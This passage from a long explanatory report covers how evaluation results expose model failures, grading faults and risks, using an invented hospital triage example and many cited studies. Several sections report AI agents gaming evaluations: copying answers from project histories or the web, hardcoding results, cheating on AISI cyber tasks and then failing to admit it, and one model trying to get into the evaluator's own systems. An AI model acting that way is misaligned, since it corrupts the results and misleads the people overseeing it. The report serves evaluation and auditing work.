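# How test and evaluation results reveal failures, errors and inconsistent outputs in machine learning models, and how these are recorded as risks

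## Scores, failures and risks

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Nobody can inspect a trained model and work out how it will respond to a new input, so the people who build, buy or regulate models test them. They give the model a set of inputs, judge its outputs and tally the judgements. This kind of test is called an evaluation, and its best-known result is a score, such as the percentage of correct answers.

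The score is a small part of what an evaluation produces. The evaluation also produces a record of every input and answer, which people can use to work out where a model goes wrong and how that could affect those who depend on it. Organisations treat the serious findings as risks, much as a hospital or an airline treats other hazards. Someone rates each risk, takes charge of it and later checks whether the fix worked. Official guidance also links testing to risk management. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a method of testing and validation, as NIST (2026) noted when it announced a new framework for that purpose. The approach applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, to language models, which produce text, and to agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps.

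### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is made up of test cases, each consisting of one input for the model and a way to judge the output. The grader, which does the judging, can be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. For a classifier, a test case produces little more than an input, an output and a grade. For an agent, it produces a transcript, the full record of one run, including the instructions, model outputs, tool calls, results and grade. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent's last message may state that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the message will pass the run.

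Evaluators average the individual grades from a benchmark (a standard, shared test) to get the overall score. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), they then routinely discard much of the data from the run, including the content of each test case, the test conditions, the responses and the individual grades. To address this, the paper presents OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

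Scores leave out even more information about agents, because agents do so much between the instruction and the grade. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deletes an entire branch of a project's code.

This report uses an invented hospital, with invented figures, as an example. The hospital wants a model to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. It tests the model on 2,000 letters that specialists have already categorized. The grader marks the model wrong on the 120 letters where its label differs from the specialists', which gives the model an accuracy of 94% and an error rate of 6%.

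### Equal accuracy, unequal cost

A model that sorts letters into urgent and routine can make two kinds of error. It can label an urgent letter routine, which clinicians call under-triage, or a routine letter urgent, which is over-triage. Suppose two more models, A and B, each sort the same 100 letters, of which 20 are urgent.

| | Model A: urgent | Model A: routine | Model B: urgent | Model B: routine |
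|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 urgent letters** | 15 right | 5 under-triaged | 19 right | 1 under-triaged |
| **80 routine letters** | 1 over-triaged | 79 right | 5 over-triaged | 75 right |

Both models get 94 letters right. Model A leaves five urgent patients in the slow queue and causes one needless urgent appointment, while model B leaves one urgent patient in the slow queue and causes five needless appointments. If the hospital counts one missed urgent letter as ten needless urgent appointments, A's errors total 51 (5 × 10 + 1) and B's total 15 (1 × 10 + 5). Clinicians have to choose this weight because the test doesn't provide it, though here any weight above one favours B.

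Recall, the share of urgent letters that a model labels urgent, is 75% for A and 95% for B. Recall and accuracy also differ in real systems. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covers ten systems for triaging referrals. One model rated spine surgery letters by urgency with 63.9% accuracy and 48.6% recall, so it missed slightly more than half of the urgent letters.

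Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. A program that labels every letter routine would score 80% on the 100 letters above while missing every urgent patient. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six language models averaged 89% accuracy, but half of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. The models did best on those cases and more often confused routine clinic visits with watching at home. Their accuracy would probably be lower in a clinic that sees few emergencies.

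A better score sometimes goes with fewer dangerous errors. In a test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference urgency most often (77.3% of responses) and under-triaged least (4.7%), while Grok 4.1 came last on both measures, with 63.3% and 13.3%. In *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, by Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), the model that agreed most with the surgeons on eyelid and eye-socket referrals instead had the highest under-triage rate, 8%. That result deserves little weight, because in a second analysis in the same paper the same model was best at catching urgent referrals, yet missed too many of them to be consistent with a rate of 8%.

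A table of labels doesn't cover all the errors in open-ended advice, because the model can also leave something out. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in real consultation cases by how much good or harm each would do. Depending on the model, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the model should have recommended and didn't, so checking only the recommendations it made would have missed them.

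### Failure cases, failure modes, inconsistencies and risks

A failure case is a single test case on which the model's output or conduct was wrong. Evaluators need to define "wrong" before they can count failures. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest rate may be partly due to a stricter definition tied to harm.

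A failure mode is a way of failing that many failure cases share. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, add that the cases should share an error mechanism or underlying cause, not just a topic. A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for consumers, shows the difference between a failure case and a failure mode. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 patient cases and ran each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to two emergency scenarios, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. Of these 33 failure cases, 28 came from the 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack, and five came from responses about a dangerous complication of diabetes. In 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke,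 the chatbot never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

The explanations in the asthma responses also consistently mentioned a warning sign, slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. This is good evidence of a failure mode, but it comes from a single scenario, and Ramaswamy and colleagues left open whether the failure extends to other acute conditions.

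Outputs are inconsistent when they differ or conflict where the task requires them to agree. Showing an inconsistency requires at least two outputs but no answer key. In the same study, when a patient described suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of 16, although the danger to the patient had not changed. A failure mode, by contrast, can be consistent, as when a model labels every letter of a certain kind as routine.

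Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) note in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that differing answers can also be harmless, such as when a question has several reasonable readings or the model has no preference among the options. They count two answers as incompatible only if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both".

A risk is a possible harm, described by its cause, severity and likelihood. Failure modes and inconsistencies are properties of a model's behaviour, but a risk also depends on where the model is used. Under-triage delays care by a day if a nurse rereads every routine letter the next morning, but the patient may lose their sight if the letter goes straight into a nine-month queue. Two hospitals should therefore record the same failure mode with different ratings.

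Safety-critical engineering has long set a target probability specifically for catastrophic failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) adopts this practice and cites the aviation figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Agents need something similar because most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common, and average accuracy does not capture it.

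### Random and systematic errors

A language model can give different outputs to the same input, so an error may be a slip that disappears on the next run or a mistake that comes back every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by running a fixed model on each question, usually at least 30 times, and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of the answers around their average. If a model labels an urgent letter urgent with probability *p*, its expected squared error is 1 − *p*, which is the sum of bias², (1 − *p*)², and variance, *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0, the model is wrong every time and the error of 1 is all bias. If *p* is 0.9, the error is 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance.

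Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is zero for the model that is always wrong and 90% for the model that is nearly always right, so it depends on the kind of error, not the amount. Graham and colleagues dispute that it is a good measure of coherence, partly because they found cases where it contradicts ordinary intuition.

The split matters to the hospital because the remedies differ. Suppose it runs the model three times on each letter and takes the majority label. If the runs are independent, the error rate drops from 10% to 2.8% when *p* is 0.9, but rises from 70% to about 78% when *p* is 0.3. When *p* is 0, the error rate stays at 100%.

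Errors can also be systematic across inputs, when they are concentrated on letters that share some property. Many classifiers give the same output every time, so all their errors are repeatable, but those errors may still be scattered over the test set without any visible pattern. Rerunning one letter cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators have to compare results across letters.

### From a scored case to a risk entry

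Evaluators usually start by reading the failure cases and setting aside the false failures, which are cases scored as wrong although the model did nothing wrong or had no fair chance. Among the remaining cases, they look for slices, sets of inputs that share a recognisable property such as scanned documents, on which the model fails unusually often. They also look for causes, since a wrong answer may come from a misread question, a miscalculation or a formatting slip (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*). They repeat or reword inputs to expose inconsistencies, use other checks to find errors for which no answer key exists, and use known failures as a starting point in the search for new ones. They then estimate the failure rate in use, which is how often the failure occurs on the inputs that a deployed model receives. With this estimate and a judgement of severity,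 the organisation can enter the finding in its risk register, the maintained list of its known risks, with a rating and an owner. The owner sees to the mitigation and a retest, and records the residual risk, which is the risk that remains.

### What the 6% leaves unknown

The invented hospital has only just started this, with 120 letters marked wrong and no count of how many were urgent. Its model could resemble A or B in the table, or be worse than either. The total also doesn't show where the errors fall. If all 120 came from one group of 200 letters, the model would fail on 60% of that group and on none of the other letters.

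The 1,880 letters marked right are also uncertain, because the hospital ran the model only once on each and a second run might get some of them wrong. Roberts (2026) allowed for this in a real study of the same task, *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, by having 23 language models each sort 20 referrals three times and reporting unanimous successes separately from two out of three. Some of the letters marked right may also be false passes, scored as right although the output was wrong or the model reached it by an unintended route. And next winter's letters may differ from the 2,000 in the test, in which case 6% is the wrong figure for the failure rate in use.

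Experts may also disagree about the answer key used to score a model. In Roberts's study, four rheumatologists independently sorted the same 20 referrals into five levels of urgency, and all four agreed on only half of them. Two categories leave less room for disagreement than five, but some letters will be borderline under any scheme.

The format of a test can also cause errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma emergency 25 times with an instruction to answer by letter, and it was wrong every time. It was right all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Free text does not always help, however. Six other models scored slightly lower with free text (78.7%) than in the exam format (81.8%) on the original cases from the ChatGPT Health study. The under-triage rate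 on the four emergency cases was 17% in the exam format, far below the 52% in the original study, but the researchers ran only one of the 16 variations and did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Somebody has to reread the 120 letters before the hospital draws any conclusion about its model.

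## Telling the model's failures from faults in the test

Some of the invented hospital's 2,000 grades may be wrong. A false failure makes evaluators look for a weakness the model doesn't have, and a false pass hides a real one. Evaluators can check a classifier's grades by rereading the inputs and labels, but for an agent they have to read transcripts, which can be thousands of steps long.

### Right answers marked wrong

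The simplest cause of a false failure is an error in the answer key. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. Correcting only the reference queries changed the marks on 12 answers by an agent named CHESS from wrong to right. For five of the 12, the human annotators had left out a keyword that keeps the query from counting duplicates. A key can also be accurate but incomplete. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test in which one Dutch word has to fit three clues, a manual review found words that fitted all three but were missing from the key.

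Unclear formatting rules cause false failures too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes several such failures in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Some tasks require an exact match but don't specify how many digits to report. An agent also fails if it reports a line in a graph as "light blue" when the answer key has "blue".

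Sometimes the instructions are clear but the grading program doesn't follow them. The prompts in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) asked models to write the letter of their answer on a new line, but the program scanned the whole response and took the last option mentioned as the answer. It therefore misread responses that gave the answer first and then explained why the other options were wrong. In one comparison, this bug created a false lead of 29.8 percentage points for a model with extra training.

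Graders can also be too strict, especially in software tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the description of a bug in a real open-source project and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentions, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the problems that nobody audited.

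An agent may also lack a fair chance because its tools don't work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity test on which performance rose by 10% once researchers installed missing software packages. They also list refusals, in which a model declines a task or stops working on it. Whether a refusal is a false failure depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to show what a model could do for an attacker, a refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. But if a hospital needs the model to sort letters, a refusal is a real failure because the letter doesn't get sorted.

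### Wrong answers marked right

A faulty answer key also produces false passes when the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it. In the database study, correcting the reference queries changed six of another agent's failures to passes and three of its passes to failures.

Other false passes come from leaked answers. Benchmarks often use public material, which then ends up in training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. Answers can also leak during the test. Mohl and colleagues show a transcript in which an agent searched a project's version history, found the human-written fix for the bug it had to fix, and copied it, including the comments.

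An agent can pass a task by guessing when few answers are plausible. Mohl and colleagues report that agents on CORE-Bench passed some tasks by guessing values that are common in scientific papers, such as a p-value below 0.05, without doing the analysis.

Tests that check too little let incomplete work through. OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too lax. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some of those passes may be good fixes, but we can't tell how many from the score. The Decoder's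 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

Agents also take shortcuts that the rules forbid. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by an unintended route. Every model tested tried this in some runs, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs per model (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These rates are lower bounds because the model AISI used to monitor the transcripts may have missed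 some attempts.

Reading the transcripts was still necessary because the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. An attempt to cheat doesn't always produce a false pass, since it may fail or a reviewer may catch it. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and knows of no successful cheating in those results.

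One AISI example shows why evaluators shouldn't simply delete faulty test cases. A configuration error had made a task impossible, so the model's failure to solve it was not evidence of its skill. But the model then tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert and was a real failure of conduct.

### Finding wrong labels without rereading everything

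Evaluators can rarely recheck a whole answer key, so they look for the labels most likely to be wrong. The pattern of right and wrong answers across many models can help them find these labels.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how common wrong labels are among the ImageNet images that models fail. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs, and people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. By the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison got wrong. Only 11% of those images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard case a researcher would want to collect. An image that every model fails is therefore more likely to have a wrong label than to be hard. The exact figures depend on who did the relabelling, because for 14% of all images the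 two efforts disagree about whether the original label is right.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more refined signal, which is whether better models do worse on a question. They gave 114 models about 21,000 multiple-choice and preference questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes the chance that a model of ability θ gives the keyed answer:

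P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor *c* is roughly the chance of guessing the keyed answer, and the ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives it. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second fit is better. With *d* at 1 the curve rises with ability, as it should on a sound question, while with *d* at 0 it falls, so the strongest models are the least likely to give the keyed answer.

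Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels, according to another language model, GPT-5.4, which assessed the responses of several strong models. This figure could be too high if strong models make the same mistakes. The method also can't always distinguish a wrong answer key from a question that is too hard for even the best models.

Land and Bikel traced the errors by hand to three sources. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule, such as preferring whichever answer meets a formatting requirement. Others inherit mistakes from older datasets, and some questions have no single best answer. On the flagged questions, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely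 to the benchmark, and in either case some of its passes are probably false.

### What to look for in a transcript

Answer patterns can help evaluators find a suspicious test case, but they don't show what happened during an agent's run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to read the transcripts, a practice they call log analysis. They read hundreds, compared their findings with reports by testing organisations and sorted the problems into 15 threats. The table is a condensed version of theirs. In it, "scaffold" means the prompts, tools and control software around a model.

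| Problem with the score | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates capability | Looking up answers; shortcuts; tampering with the grading software | Agents found the solutions to security challenges in online blogs |
| Understates capability | Deliberate underperformance; missing or faulty tools; grading faults; refusals | A scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one set of tasks by 16% |
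| Predicts usefulness poorly | Weak scaffolds; tight limits on time or text; recurring obstacles; progress that earns no credit; poor quality of correct work | Project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench |
| Hides danger | Costly actions; broken rules; dangerous reasoning | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the right amount |

The first two rows correspond to false passes and false failures. The other two concern grades that may be correct and still mislead.

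Kirgis and colleagues also propose four principles for reading transcripts. The first is to decide what the analysis is for, because that determines how much proof it needs. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can tolerate false alarms, since people can check a few flagged runs, but must not miss a real case. Someone estimating how often a behaviour causes failure has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases. The second is to make sure the transcript is complete enough for the question. A reader can't decide whether an agent broke the rules without seeing all the instructions it received.

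The third is to write a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present, and to test it against human judgements on transcripts that were not used to write it. The fourth is to compare how common the behaviour is in passed and failed runs. If a shortcut appears almost only in runs that failed anyway, it has not inflated the score by much. Evaluators should avoid claims about causes unless they have run an experiment.

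Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of reading on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviours described in a rubric, and checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand.

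The transcripts contained both kinds of scoring fault. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's own answers online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Scores could also be too low. Agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The AssistantBench instructions were to return a blank if agents couldn't find an answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to give an answer and a failure marker. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

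The 40% figure doesn't mean that obstacles caused 40% of the failures. On two of the three benchmarks, agents had at least one failed tool call in nearly every run, even when they succeeded. By the fourth principle, a problem that appears in nearly every run can't by itself explain why some runs failed.

In a separate analysis, Kapoor and colleagues discarded a whole set of results from τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. One of the scaffolds supplied with the benchmark included real test cases among its worked examples, so the agents had seen some of the answers. The team found this only after paying for the runs.

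### A benchmark with 25 faulty tasks out of 50

Kirgis and colleagues tested their principles on the same airline benchmark. In it, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. The usual score is pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed.

The researchers first looked for tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. These patterns helped them write a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read the failed run, the policy and the answer key, and had to check whether the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and whether a fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

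Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so including them had nearly halved the score. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as expected if most of them were close to impossible.

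However, the corrected figure may be somewhat too high. The judges' rubric ended the review of any run that the benchmark had graded as a success, so the judges could find false failures but not false passes. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a fault. An earlier manual check by researchers at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, of which 20 were among the 25 faulty tasks. As judges, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but wrongly flagged 12 other tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but wrongly flagged nine.

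The transcripts also showed a weakness that the corrected score did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, because real customers would soon learn to press for exceptions.

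### Scanners and their accuracy

Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so evaluators increasingly use scanners, which are language models instructed to flag a particular problem. Mohl and colleagues built four scanners and measured how often they were right. One looks for access to the answer, one for tool failures, one for ambiguous answer formats and one for tasks that an agent could pass by guessing.

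The researchers started from an existing checklist of 30 criteria for a valid agent benchmark, kept those that a reader could verify from a transcript, and adapted a few of them. They wrote a rubric for each scanner with a scale from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether runs pass). Five people graded 770 transcripts without help from the scanners. Because real flaws were rare in this development set, the researchers also planted artificial ones in some tasks. They used this material to revise the scanners' instructions, then froze the instructions before moving on to new transcripts. Each scanner ran on two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

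For the final test, human reviewers graded 742 transcripts. A random sample would have contained few flaws, so the researchers aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark and reweighted the results to represent the full set. In the table below, transcripts graded 2 or 3 count as flawed. Recall is the share of flawed transcripts that the scanner flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers confirmed.

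| Scanner | Transcripts reviewed | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: precision | Sonnet 4.6: recall | Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 333 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 163 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Passing by guessing | 79 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Tool failure | 167 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

The guessing scanner on GPT-5.4 missed little, and reviewers confirmed most of its flags. But about five out of six flags from the tool-failure scanner on GPT-5.4 were false alarms. That scanner still agreed with people on 88% of transcripts, which is easy to achieve when most transcripts have no flaw. The estimates are imprecise because the reviewers confirmed only 10 tool failures, 19 guessable runs and 20 ambiguous formats. The 95% confidence interval for the 74% recall on tool failures runs from 42% to 100%.

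Many of the false alarms came from missing context. The GPT-5.4 scanner treated missing software packages in CORE-Bench as tool failures, though installing them is part of the task. Both scanners flagged nearly every run of CVE-Bench for access to the answer, because that benchmark asks agents to break into websites and find hidden information.

The human reviewers of the 742 test transcripts could see the scanners' output, which weakens the results. Reviewers may be more inclined to see a flaw after reading a confident explanation of it, and may look less closely when they know the scanner found nothing. Both effects would make the scanners appear more accurate than they are. The data show some sign of this. Agreement between scanner and reviewer on the four-point scale, corrected for chance, was higher on the test set than on the development set in seven of eight comparisons, although software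 usually does worse on new data than on the data its developers tuned it on. The two sets contain different benchmarks, which could also explain the difference. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which used models to find wrong labels in a language benchmark, suggests remedying such problems with a second review without the model's highlights and a random sample of items that the model did not flag.

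The flaws themselves are on firmer ground than the accuracy figures, because anyone can check them in the transcripts. Mohl and colleagues report problems in five benchmarks:

- **CORE-Bench** had the most. Besides the format and guessing problems described above, the code that draws a graph often contains the answer that agents are supposed to get by running the analysis.
- **SWE-bench Verified** exposed fixes through project histories, and some bug descriptions spelled out the solution. Some of its tests also relied on requirements that agents couldn't infer.
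- **CVE-Bench** defines success vaguely, and one agent apparently remembered a secret key from its training data. The reviewers were unsure whether using the key was a violation.
- **KernelBench**, a test of code for graphics processors, has conflicting instructions about the form of the answer. The reviewers rated this as a potential flaw only.
- **Terminal-Bench 2.0** has one task whose answer is a single digit, which gives a guess a 10% chance. The agent that tried to exploit this failed.

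Another approach is to have models inspect the test materials directly. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an agent check the instructions, environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported suspected major problems in 25.7% of them, from 13.2% in mathematics to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. The agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had listed independently, and 58.3% of its findings for that benchmark matched an item on the list. Its true precision is probably higher because the list was incomplete, but a person still has to confirm each finding. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of a similar audit of 50 complex biology tasks at under $15.

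### Would better benchmarks make this unnecessary?

Although most of these faults lie in the tests, writing better tests may not remove the need to read transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly specified benchmark would not need transcripts checked for scoring faults, but they doubt that anyone can build one. Agents keep finding routes that the designers did not foresee, and longer tasks give them more room to do so.

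The history of SWE-bench supports them. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI still found at least 82 faulty ones. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be an improvement, but about 30% of its tasks are broken. Wang and colleagues found most of their suspected faults without transcripts, though, which suggests that more careful design would prevent many such faults. Transcripts are most useful for finding problems that no designer anticipated and model behavior that doesn't show in the result.

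A harder objection is that scanners are models too, so they also need to be evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task. The results from Mohl and colleagues support this for guessing but not for tool failures, where the scanner would have needed to know what the benchmark's designers intended. For now, scanners are useful for choosing which transcripts a person reads first, but their results are a poor basis for declaring a benchmark sound.

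### Checking the passes as well

If evaluators check only the failures, every correction improves the model's score. Guo shows how large this effect can be on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify. When Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the objects that people had found in each image, the model also lost credit for matching wrong labels, and the gain shrank to 1.0 point. The second comparison leaves out images with no valid answer, but most of the apparent improvement had come from making corrections only in the model's favour.

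A fair comparison between models also requires reviewing their wrong answers by the same rule. In *The Shared Word*, the researchers first reviewed the wrong answers of only some models, then realised that this was unfair to the rest. They could not check all 18,866 distinct wrong answers, so they reviewed every one that occurred at least six times, added the acceptable ones to the answer key, and rescored all the models.

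At the invented hospital, a specialist can do both checks. The specialist rereads the 120 letters marked wrong and finds that in 20 of them the label was wrong and the model was right. That leaves 100 errors, or 5%. The specialist then rereads a random 200 of the 1,880 letters marked right and finds two on which the label and the model were both wrong. If the same 1% holds for all 1,880, the test missed about 19 errors, which brings the total to about 119 and the error rate back to almost 6%.

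Wrong labels are more common among the failures (17%) than among the passes (1%), much as on ImageNet. But there are almost 16 times as many passes, so the two corrections nearly cancel out. To avoid the problem in the scanner study, the specialist should reread passes and failures in mixed order, without seeing the model's label or the original one.

The second check corrects the error rate but doesn't identify most of the missing errors. The hospital now knows of 102 letters that the model got wrong, and about 17 more are probably among the 1,680 that nobody has reread.

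## Finding the kinds of input on which a model fails

At the invented hospital, the specialist confirmed 100 errors among the letters that the grader had marked wrong. To see whether these errors are concentrated in a few kinds of letter, the hospital has to compare error rates between slices.

### Splitting results by known properties

The easiest slices to check are those that someone has already labelled. The hospital's mail system records whether each letter arrived as typed text or as a scanned page, so the hospital can split its results by format in a few minutes.

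| | Letters | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanned** | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| **Typed** | 1,700 | 55 | 3.2% |
| **All** | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

The model makes more errors in total on typed letters, but it is between four and five times as likely to fail on a scanned letter as on a typed one. Counting errors alone would therefore have identified the wrong group. If the model did as well on scans as on typed letters, it would make about 10 errors on them instead of 45, and its overall error rate would drop to 3.2%.

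Even if the roughly 19 errors that the test probably missed were all in typed letters, the error rate for typed letters would rise only to 4.4%, so the grading does not explain the gap. The hospital should still repeat the comparison for under-triage alone, because a slice with an average error rate can contain most of the missed urgent patients.

*The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2022) describes comparing a model's performance across groups as a standard way to audit it, with groups defined by demographics, lighting conditions or the hospital that supplied the data. In an influential 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems were much less accurate for women with darker skin.

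People tend to split test results by properties that are easy to compute. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing evaluation results. These projects split results by 17 kinds of property. Nearly all came from existing annotations, such as the subject area, or from a few lines of code, such as the length of the text. Only one, the topic, needed machine learning.

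### Searching combinations of recorded features

A model may do acceptably on two groups of patients and badly on those who belong to both. The number of combinations grows quickly, so evaluators need a program to search them. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, ran such a search on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built the model for the study, based it on a system already in use at 19 hospitals, and tested it on 60,998 patient stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Each stay had 91 recorded features, covering illnesses, age, sex, the hospital and the circumstances of admission.

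Over all patients, the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.986. The AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Their method, AFISP, first uses the 91 features to find the subset of the data on which the model does worst. It shrinks this subset until the model's AUROC on it falls below a threshold. Here the threshold was 0.944, the AUROC of a baseline model, and the model fell below it when the subset was about a tenth of the data. A second program then looks for rules, with up to three features each, that distinguish these patients from the rest. The researchers kept a rule only if the model's AUROC on the patients it described was significantly below the threshold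 and the effect was large enough to matter.

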